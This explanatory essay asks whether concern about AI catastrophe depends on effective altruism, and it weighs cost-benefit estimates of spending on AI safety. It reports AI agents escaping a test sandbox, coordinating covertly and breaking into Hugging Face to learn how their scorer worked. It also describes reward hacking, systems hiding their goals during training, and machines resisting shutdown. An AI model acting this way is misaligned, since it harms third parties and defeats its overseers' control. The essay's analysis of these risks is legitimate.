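# AI safety without effective altruism, and the charge that the movement is a cult

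## Effective altruism, the rationalists and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reason to do the most good, and also the community organised around that idea. It grew out of moral philosophy and charity evaluation in the 2000s. Its members pay for malaria nets, campaign against factory farming and, increasingly, work on AI safety, the research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Many organisations that warn about dangerous AI have founders, staff or donors with ties to EA. The rationalist community, a neighbouring network, was discussing the same danger before EA had its name. By autumn 2026, when Trump administration officials were openly attacking EA, critics often treated EA, the rationalists and AI safety as one thing.

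### The core commitments

EA has no binding creed. The nearest thing to an official account is *The Definition of Effective Altruism* by William MacAskill (2019), a philosopher who helped to found the movement. It describes an intellectual project, to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and a practical project, to act on the answers. "Good" tentatively means wellbeing, and everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

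The first commitment is impartial concern. In MacAskill's precise version, two possible worlds with the same finite set of people are equally good if each person in one can be paired with a person in the other who is exactly as well off. So a world where Ann thrives and Bo suffers is no better than one where Bo thrives and Ann suffers, even if Ann is your compatriot. Most members soften this in practice. *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022), from the movement's career-advice charity, 80,000 Hours, allows that some special concern is "reasonable and good", and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* applies impartiality only to the resources a person has chosen to devote to altruism. Impartiality is also less settled than the rest of the definition of effective altruism. In a 2015 survey of EA leaders that MacAskill reports, 52.5 per cent wanted the definition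 to include impartiality and the focus on wellbeing, and 25 per cent did not.

Maximising is much less controversial, since every definition that MacAskill reviews includes it. One can do more good by giving more or by getting more good out of whatever one gives, and his definition covers only the second. Someone who gives away one per cent of a salary and chooses the recipient carefully is practising EA by this definition. Of the leaders surveyed in 2015, 80 per cent opposed including any duty of sacrifice in the definition. Ordinary members feel more obliged than that suggests. In a 2017 survey with 1,843 respondents, 56.5 per cent saw EA as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent saw it as an opportunity. MacAskill warns that this sample was not random, and the 2017 survey did not offer "both", which had been the most popular answer in 2015.

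Most charities take their cause as given and try to serve it well, whereas effective altruists also ask which cause to serve. Their usual test has three parts: how large a problem is, how few people already work on it, and how much progress more effort would bring. The movement's introductory page, *Effective altruism in depth*, applies the test to pandemics. It puts American spending on preventing them at around $8 billion a year, against around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism over the last decade. By the same page's figures, terrorism killed about 500,000 people in fifty years, while COVID-19 alone killed over 21 million. These figures don't settle where the next dollar should go, because that also depends on how much progress it would bring, the third part of the test. The Centre for Effective Altruism is confident that limited resources force such choices, but somewhat less confident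 in this way of making them.

The last commitment is to judging actions by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Centre for Effective Altruism's example compares a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives with the certainty of saving five. The gamble saves 0.1 × 100 = 10 lives in expectation, so it is the better choice by this standard, although nine times out of ten it saves nobody. The Centre lists this, too, among the ideas it holds less confidently. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which reports the movement's own survey, Pedersen and Moss found that respondents were on average fairly comfortable with supporting long shots. When asked about the stricter position of being roughly risk-neutral, even if that meant a greater chance of achieving nothing, they were on average neither for nor against it.

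All this looks a lot like utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. An Economist leader of October 2026, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, makes that comparison and complains that effective altruists turn ethics into an optimisation problem and play down duties such as keeping promises. MacAskill replies that effective altruists need not believe that people must always sacrifice their own interests for a greater benefit to others, that any means are allowed, or that total wellbeing is all that matters. He seems right about the definition, but his reply is less convincing as a description of the people, because 52.8 per cent of respondents to the 2017 survey said they leaned towards utilitarianism.

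### Longtermism

Many members also accept longtermism, which the core commitments do not entail. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes it, roughly, as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be enormously many of them, and that what we do now can affect whether they live and how well.

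Longtermists therefore worry above all about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Their argument rests on expected value. If a trillion people could live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation, which is more than almost any health charity could hope to save. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in a 2003 paper. According to *History of EA*, a post on the movement's online forum, he argued that delays to technology could mean losing billions of happy lives that humanity might otherwise create by settling other star systems, and the paper influenced many who now give priority to existential risks.

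One can accept impartiality and maximising and still reject any of the three steps. The third is probably the weakest, since it requires some ability to predict what present actions will do over centuries. The Economist's leader in the Hindustan Times argues that nobody can reliably do sums that depend on unknown populations, discount rates and future technologies. The movement itself is split. Pedersen and Moss asked respondents whether they agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral, but the answers clustered on either side of it. When the same respondents divided up the movement's resources, they gave about 35 per cent to longtermist causes (a category that included global catastrophic risks), 37 per cent to present-day human causes and 24 per cent to animals.

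### From charity to AI

The movement's starting point is an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. According to an AFP explainer in Hong Kong's The Standard (October 2026), Singer argued that reasonable people agree one should ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, and that distance makes no moral difference, so they should also give up larger comforts to save lives in foreign countries. His argument concerns how much people owe and does not settle which charity should get the money.

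Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld took up that second matter in 2007, when they left jobs in finance to start GiveWell. Charity evaluators then tended to look at overheads and executive pay, but GiveWell tried to estimate how much good a donation did. *Effective altruism in depth* cites GiveWell's finding that insecticide-treated nets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments of rich countries often spend over $1 million to save one life at home. In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, both Oxford philosophers, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, followed in 2011.

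The two Oxford groups then needed a legal parent organization, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted on its name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". They did not expect the public to hear much of the name, but within two years Singer had used "effective altruism" in a TED talk and it had become the label for the whole movement.

AI slowly became a higher priority within effective altruism. In 2015 global poverty clearly led the movement's surveys of its members' priorities. By 2024 AI risk had drawn level, and 35 per cent of respondents called it a top priority, against 30 per cent for global health and poverty. The three-part test partly explains the change. If AI might one day escape human control, the problem is huge, and *Effective altruism in depth* says only a few thousand researchers work on aligning AI with human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making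 it more powerful. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public, and donors close to the movement began to fund the field.

Pedersen and Moss also found that members who were more engaged in EA rated AI risk higher. A charitable explanation is that they had heard the arguments at length; a less charitable one is that they wanted to fit in. People who disagree may also leave. Survey answers of this kind are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

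The movement's worst public failure came from one of its donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune and give it away, funded several EA organisations with money from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

### The rationalist community

The rationalist community formed separately from effective altruism, on a handful of blogs. Its central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote a long series of blog posts called the Sequences about how people reason badly and how they might reason better. LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009, became the community's home. Its members study cognitive biases and probability theory, and they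 want to hold true beliefs and achieve their goals, which need not be altruistic.

The two groups came to AI in different ways. Many effective altruists turned to it after comparing it with poverty and animal suffering, while Yudkowsky started with it. But their ideas were connected early. In January 2003, almost nine years before the vote in Oxford, a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology, wrote an entry titled "EffectiveAltruism". It compared a donation to an AIDS charity with less emotionally satisfying ways of doing more good, and named work towards the Singularity, the hoped-for arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, as the best of them.

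Over the next decade the two networks grew together, above all in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their members read the same blogs, liked to argue with explicit probabilities, and were willing to follow an argument to a strange conclusion. The Standard describes a heavy overlap in membership and ideas, but some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and some effective altruists want nothing to do with the rationalists. Anyone who wants to judge effective altruism by the conduct of a rationalist group has to show first that the group was part of the movement.

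### AI safety and AI ethics

People can work in AI safety without joining either community. Much of the field consists of engineering problems. Researchers try to stop small changes to an image from fooling a vision system, to understand what happens inside a neural network, or to keep criminals from using a chatbot to plan an attack. The part called alignment aims to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, and the worry about losing control mostly belongs to this part. That worry now extends to existing systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the test environment that was supposed to confine them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

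In these debates, AI ethics means work on harms from present AI systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. A hiring program that marks down women is a typical case. AI ethics overlaps with AI safety, since some broad definitions of safety include bias and surveillance. But the two fields have different histories and often compete for attention, and some of the harshest critics of EA come from AI ethics. The claim that AI safety is an EA project is worth debating for research on loss of control or extinction, but it has little to do with work such as keeping a self-driving car from hitting a pedestrian.

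### Two questions

Critics of the movement tend to argue both that its fears about AI are exaggerated and that its members behave like a cult. The Economist, which shares several of the critics' worries, remarks in its leader that opponents of AI "doomerism" find it "easier to play the nerd than the ball".

The first complaint raises the question of whether the worry about AI depends on EA. This is partly a question of whether the argument logically requires impartiality, longtermism or bets on tiny probabilities, or only ordinary concern for people now alive. It is also a factual question about who else is worried and who pays for the work. The second complaint raises the question of whether EA is cult-like, which depends on how the movement recruits, what it asks of people, whether they can disagree with its leaders, and what happens to them when they leave.

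Whether EA is a cult and whether it is right about the dangers of AI are separate questions. A group could put intolerable pressure on its members and still be right about a technical danger. If thousands of people with no connection to EA shared its fears, that would not clear the movement of the charge. Whether an AI system can escape human control depends on the system, though bad group habits would be a reason to trust members less when they say how confident they are.

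## Which assumptions the case for AI risk needs

The argument for worrying about AI often starts with the trillions of people who might one day live. It can just as well start with people who are alive now, and in that form it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Very capable AI is likely to arrive soon.
2. It may pursue goals that its makers did not intend, or people may misuse it.
3. People may fail to stop it.
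4. The harm could be catastrophic.
5. Action now can lower the risk.
6. So lowering the risk deserves serious effort.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are factual claims about what engineers will build, how the systems will behave and whether anyone can control them. Someone can accept or reject all four whether she is a committed effective altruist or cares only about her own family. Premise 4 combines a factual claim about the size of the harm with a judgement about how bad it would be. The step from the premises to the conclusion requires a moral assumption, but a much weaker one than effective altruism or longtermism.

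### The premises one by one

The evidence for premise 1 is mostly trends. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that the computing power used to train AI models doubled about every six months during the deep-learning boom, much faster than before 2010. They also cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. Sceptics reply that the trends will hit limits, or that human thinking contains something computers cannot reproduce. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online list from 2023, cites a British poll in which 11 per cent of respondents thought human-level AI would never come and another 16 per cent expected it only after 2050. Whether premise 1 is true does not depend on what we owe to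 strangers or to the unborn.

Premise 2 has two halves. Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it until the scores rise. The score only approximates what they want, and systems have often found ways to raise it without doing what the developers wanted. Shulman and Thornley mention a program that paused Tetris forever so that it could not lose. Researchers also trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model still steered skilfully but went as far right as it could, because that was the goal it had learned. The other half requires only a malicious person. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a data centre full of AI biochemists of Nobel quality that could invent a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox.

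On premise 3, Shulman and Thornley argue that a system able to plan might work out that it cannot achieve its goal if someone switches it off. It would then have a reason to behave well in training and hide its real goal until it was too powerful to stop. Competition adds to the danger because, other things equal, the developer that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to release a risky system. Sceptics disagree on engineering and political grounds. They expect that people will keep control of the hardware, that off-switches will work, or that many AI systems will hold one another in check.

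The moral part of premise 4 is hard to reject, though a few people do. In a 2023 survey that the *Taxonomy* cites, 10 per cent of respondents said the universe would be better without humans. But one needs no theory to think that the deaths of millions or billions of people would be terrible, and the premise does not require extinction. In a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who are sceptical of most talk of AI doom still call an AI-enabled nuclear holocaust "unthinkable", even if it left survivors.

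Premise 5 has the least evidence behind it. Research on controlling AI might work, achieve very little, or even help developers build dangerous systems sooner. Nobody has yet averted an AI catastrophe in a way that others could measure, so any estimate of what a given sum of money would achieve is a guess.

Getting from these premises to the conclusion requires believing that mass death among living people is very bad and that a realistic chance of preventing it is worth paying for. Most people already believe both, which is why they pay for fire brigades and vaccines. Self-interest or patriotism is enough, since the reader is among the people at risk, so the argument does not need impartial concern for everyone. It does not need maximising either, because "serious effort" does not mean more effort than anything else gets. It does use expected value, but only in the mild form used by anyone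 who buys fire insurance.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, similarly trace the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment research largely to a disagreement about probability. Alignment researchers generally think that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if not zero. Bristow and colleagues also describe a difference in values. Alignment researchers mainly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas people in AI ethics give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which work to fund.

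### What the risk is worth to living people

"Serious effort" is vague, and a dollar figure makes it more precise. American government agencies routinely value safety in dollars, based on what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. Agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

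The benefit of a safety measure is then:

population × reduction in each person's risk of death × value of a statistical life

In a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, a programme that lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage point saves 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, these are worth $3.4 trillion. If the reduction is a hundred times smaller, the programme saves 3,400 lives, worth $34 billion, which would not justify spending hundreds of billions. The result is only as reliable as the estimate of how much risk the money removes, which is premise 5.

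Shulman and Thornley do a more careful version of this sum for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates mostly from Toby Ord, who gives a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, so the risk is 17 per cent over the century and about 1.85 per cent over a decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, they put an average American's risk of dying in one during the next decade at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

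They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list total $319.6 billion. About $300 billion of that is for pandemic measures, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance.

For the benefit, they assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage point. Each American's risk of death then falls by five-ninths of that, which saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, these are worth $1.27 trillion. Agencies also count future benefits for less than present ones. Shulman and Thornley therefore pretend that every dollar of cost comes at the start and every benefit at the end of the decade, and apply the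 highest official discount rate, 7 per cent a year:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

So the package is worth about 1.6 times its cost, even though the calculation excludes everyone outside the United States. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, a life worth $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

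This argument depends on the package reducing the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make that plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, which differ only in the things we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. They call this a low bar and admit that a full defence would take more space than they have. For pandemics, they have a second argument that doesn't rely on such guesses. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so lowering the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is worth up to $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost less than that. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates "the most speculative".

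The AI measures are therefore worth pricing separately. On the cautious assumptions, where a 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion on AI breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 points, or one in 65,000. The whole package needs a far larger reduction to break even. But a reduction of only 0.001 points would be worth about $6.5 billion, less than the AI measures might cost.

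When Shulman and Thornley released the working paper in 2024, Shulman was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to EA, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. A reader who distrusts their inputs for that reason can put other numbers into the method, which is the government's own.

Jones's model covers AI alone and assumes an entirely selfish decision-maker, with no concern for future generations. He reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. He then allows that money may not buy much safety. In his main scenario, AI carries a one-time 1 per cent risk of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

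In this model, any spending is worthwhile only if the product of two numbers exceeds one. The first is the amount people would pay to remove all the removable risk. Jones values the remaining life of an average American, ten years from now, at about 120 years' income, so this amount is 1 per cent × ½ × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. The second is the effectiveness of spending over the ten years, ½ × 10 = 5. The product is 3, so spending is worthwhile, and the best amount is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. If the extinction risk is only 0.1 per cent, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount is zero.

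Jones also ran ten million simulations with risks anywhere between zero and 2 per cent and a wide range of values for the other inputs. On average, the best amount to spend on AI safety was 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and nothing in 33 per cent. These sums are large mostly because governments value life so highly. Jones compares them with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he concedes that this was not clearly the right amount. His figures for how well the money would work are as much a guess as Shulman and Thornley's. But the simulations show that a selfish person could want a great deal of spending on AI safety, or none, depending on the facts.

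### Living people and other reasons

Effective altruists themselves noticed that they were making the argument harder than necessary. Scott Alexander, a blogger read by both rationalists and effective altruists, complained in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that much discussion of AI in the movement began by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He cited Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. If that is roughly right, he wrote, then for anyone under about 50 the danger is that AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

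Alexander then looked for cases in which longtermism would change the answer. Suppose one could either save a billion people from poverty for certain or have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion, and that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Both options are then worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. But Alexander had to invent a guaranteed way to lift a billion people out of poverty to get this result, and he doubts real choices look like that. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 living people, whom good health charities could save for around $30 million. He thinks $30 million spent on existential risk could probably achieve a much better chance than one in a million.

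Alexander's version depends more on "soon" in premise 1. If dangerous AI were two centuries away, a longtermist would still have reason to worry, but nobody alive today would be at risk. An argument based on the danger to living people therefore weakens with each decade added to the forecast.

The headline estimate in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Ord gives several reasons to care. The plainest is that such a catastrophe could kill everyone alive. Another is the loss of all that future people might have done and enjoyed. Ord also argues that earlier generations built up what we have, and ours would be the one that let it end. Finally, he suggests that humanity may matter on a cosmic scale. The introduction to an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby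 Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, presents his concern for future generations as one that people can reach from common sense, rules of conduct, cooperation, virtue or a wish to keep options open.

These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. A conservative who feels bound to pass on what she inherited has reason to oppose a gamble with civilisation, but she need not make the welfare of future generations her "number one moral concern", as the interview's introduction puts it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete. Ordinary opinion on the subject seems open to change. Shulman and Thornley report a 2019 survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider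 long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. So most people needed a prompt before they shared the longtermist view that extinction is uniquely bad, whereas people object to being killed without any prompting.

### Where EA commitments matter

Many effective altruists believe that AI deserves more effort than malaria, factory farming or nuclear war. This claim is stronger than the conclusion above, and it relies on more of effective altruism's own assumptions.

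Longtermism changes how the threat from AI compares with that from nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1 per cent, since survivors would probably recover. He puts the chance that AI destroys those prospects at 10 per cent. On these estimates, AI is about twice as big a threat as nuclear war for someone who counts the deaths of living people, and a hundred times as big for a longtermist. Shulman and Thornley accordingly expect a strong longtermist to move money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics, even to projects that fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

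Malaria charities are a harder comparison for AI safety. A government that will pay $7 million to save a life can approve many projects that a careful donor should refuse, because GiveWell's best charities save a life for about $5,500. If an impartial donor who counts only living people had $10 billion to spend, malaria nets at that price would save about 1.8 million of them. To match that, the same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by about 0.036 percentage points, more than twenty times the reduction needed to pass the government's test. The comparison is rough, and it understates the case for AI safety in one way, because charities could not spend $10 billion on nets at so low a price. AI safety may well meet the donor's standard, but the cost-benefit case does not show that it does. Longtermism closes the gap by adding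 a vast number of future lives to the benefits of AI safety.

Longtermism also changes how much a society should give up to prevent catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley define a strong longtermist policy as one that treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. A government that adopted this policy might pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly risky technologies, or shut people away in underground colonies so that they could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would accept this and that longtermists should not ask for it.

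Shulman and Thornley also think most of the extra sacrifice would reduce the risk only slightly, because precautions overlap. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of spreading to more than a thousand people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, cutting the total by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network had already halved the second chance, safer laboratories would cut the total by only a quarter of a point. Refuges for survivors are the main precaution that living people would not pay for to protect themselves. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each a year out of concern for the future, that would come to $1.65 billion, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough for extensive refuges.

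The assumptions also matter when probabilities are tiny. If one counts a trillion future people, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction saves a thousand lives in expectation. If one counts only the 340 million living Americans, it saves a third of a life, worth about $3.4 million. The second figure is limited by the number of people alive, while the first grows with the estimate of future population. In *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, an interview with the philosopher David Thorstad, the hosts ask whether such estimates should come from calculations of what the universe could hold or from ordinary demographic projections. Someone who counts only living people doesn't need to answer that question.

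Some worries about AI matter little unless future people count morally. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill mentions the danger that people solve the alignment problem and then use AI to lock in bad values permanently. That might kill nobody, so a calculation about mortality would miss it. Some people would also give moral weight to digital minds, AI systems that can be well or badly off. This could strengthen the case for AI risk by adding potential victims, or weaken it by allowing for the view, listed in the *Taxonomy*, that AI replacing humanity could be good.

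MacAskill also warned that the agreement between longtermists and everyone else was fragile. If the movement persuaded people that AI was enormously important without persuading them to care about future generations, he argued, they might notice how much they themselves stood to gain from it and try to speed it up. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has since worked through this possibility. He counts only people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he supposes, they have on average 40 more years to live. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

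(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If the gain is only 20 extra years, the limit falls to one in three, still a lot more than most people would accept. Bostrom then allows for delay, during which AI becomes safer but people go on dying of other causes. In most of his scenarios the best delay is a few years at most, though it is longer when the starting risk is high and safety improves steadily. He notes that his earlier work showed that very long delays can be best if one counts everyone who might ever live.

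This result is a problem for the claim that longtermism makes no difference, because two people may both believe premises 1 to 5 and the one who cares only about people alive now may want AI sooner. But few people care only about their own life expectancy. By Bostrom's calculation, a launch would also be worthwhile if it were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gave the rest slightly more than 1,400 years of life, and hardly anyone would agree to that. Existing people also want their children to live and the world to carry on. Someone who wants AI sooner still has good reason to pay for safety in the meantime. Jones, whose decision-maker is just as selfish, assumes that AI is coming and asks only how much to spend on making it less dangerous.

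### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

A critic can accept the arithmetic and still object to the numbers that go into it. Many of these numbers come from effective altruists, who often assign probabilities to unprecedented events. Ord's 10 per cent for AI, for example, is a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 multiplied by a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it comes. Both factors are his own judgement, so their product is not a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call such estimates "pseudo-quantification". They point out that governments must choose which dangers to prepare for, and that an alien invasion, for example, gets little attention. They argue that forecasts of rare or unique events should not guide policy unless the system is purely physical, as with an asteroid's path.

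Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on the method used. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a contest on the risks of AI held by the Future Fund, the charitable fund attached to FTX, put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent. Bates called this a very radical claim in a contest whose error bars ran from 7 to 35 per cent. He argued that when every step in a chain is uncertain by factors of ten or more, an average can mislead, because a few very dangerous possibilities pull it up even though the risk is low in most of the possible worlds. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

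Surveys of AI researchers are a partial answer, since they do not rest on the judgement of a few philosophers. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and the mean was above 10 per cent. But people who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting it, and Shulman and Thornley admit that in an earlier survey small changes of wording moved the answers implausibly far. Forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI. In August 2021 a group of them predicted how AI would do on four benchmarks by June 2022, and two of the four results fell outside the group's 90 per cent confidence range. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that AI is moving faster than expected, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that forecasts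 about AI are poor.

The behaviour of AI systems is better evidence for some of the premises. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim had been to find out how the test's scorer worked.

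The essay in Breakthrough Journal gives a less alarming account of the same event. The agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded undetected cheating. They then faced impossible tasks with an almost unlimited computing budget in a badly secured test environment, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

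All of that may be true without refuting premise 2. The premise requires only that a system may pursue something its makers did not intend, not that it has volition or consciousness. Training that rewards undetected cheating is one way this happens. The comparison with test flights is also less reassuring because the agents broke into a company that had no part in the test. The incident is weaker evidence for premise 3. The containment failed, but OpenAI had removed some of the protection itself, and people eventually stopped the agents. On premise 4, a break-in at one company does not show how likely it is that an AI system will kill millions.

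So the objection succeeds against precise figures for the risk of catastrophe. It is weaker against the claim that the risk is worth some effort, although that claim also needs a rough probability. In Jones's model, spending is justified if the risk is 1 per cent and pointless if it is 0.1 per cent, and no incident so far shows which figure is closer to the truth. But anyone who thinks the risk cannot be estimated has no basis for calling it negligible either. With that much uncertainty, it is sensible to look for precautions that are worth their cost across a wide range of estimates. An obvious one is properly securing the environments in which companies test their AI agents, which would have been worth doing in July 2026 just to protect Hugging Face.

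## People who worry about AI without sharing effective altruism

The case for worrying about AI does not require effective altruism's moral outlook, and people were making it sixty years before the movement had a name. In a 1951 talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected them to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

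Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that a machine may act too fast for anyone to step in once it has started. He concluded that its makers had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". He had in mind stories such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a wish comes true exactly as worded, with horrible results.

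The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Good nevertheless began his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good later suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction".

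Turing, Wiener and Good had thus stated the core of premises 2 and 3, that a machine may pursue the wrong goal and that people may fail to stop it. Their alarm did not depend on the trillions of people who might live in the future. But they had no such machine to study, and Good thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000.

### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the current AI boom, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He had believed that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. His main reason was that thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and share them at once. He told the BBC it was as if "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it". People can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking and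 writing. Hinton also feared that bad actors would misuse AI.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal changed his mind at about the same time, after using ChatGPT. He has said he wondered whether his grandson would have a life in twenty years. He particularly fears AI agents that try to preserve themselves, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

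Stuart Russell of Berkeley was asking about the problem by 1995, when the first edition of his standard AI textbook, written with Peter Norvig, closed with a discussion of what would happen if the field succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that the usual way of building AI is mistaken. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective that omits something people care about, and a capable machine sacrifices it to meet the objective. Such a machine will also resist being switched off, he says, because a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so once it's off. Russell's remedy is a machine that is unsure what people want and therefore lets them correct it. His ethics are close to utilitarianism, but a Kantian could accept his diagnosis because it is about engineering.

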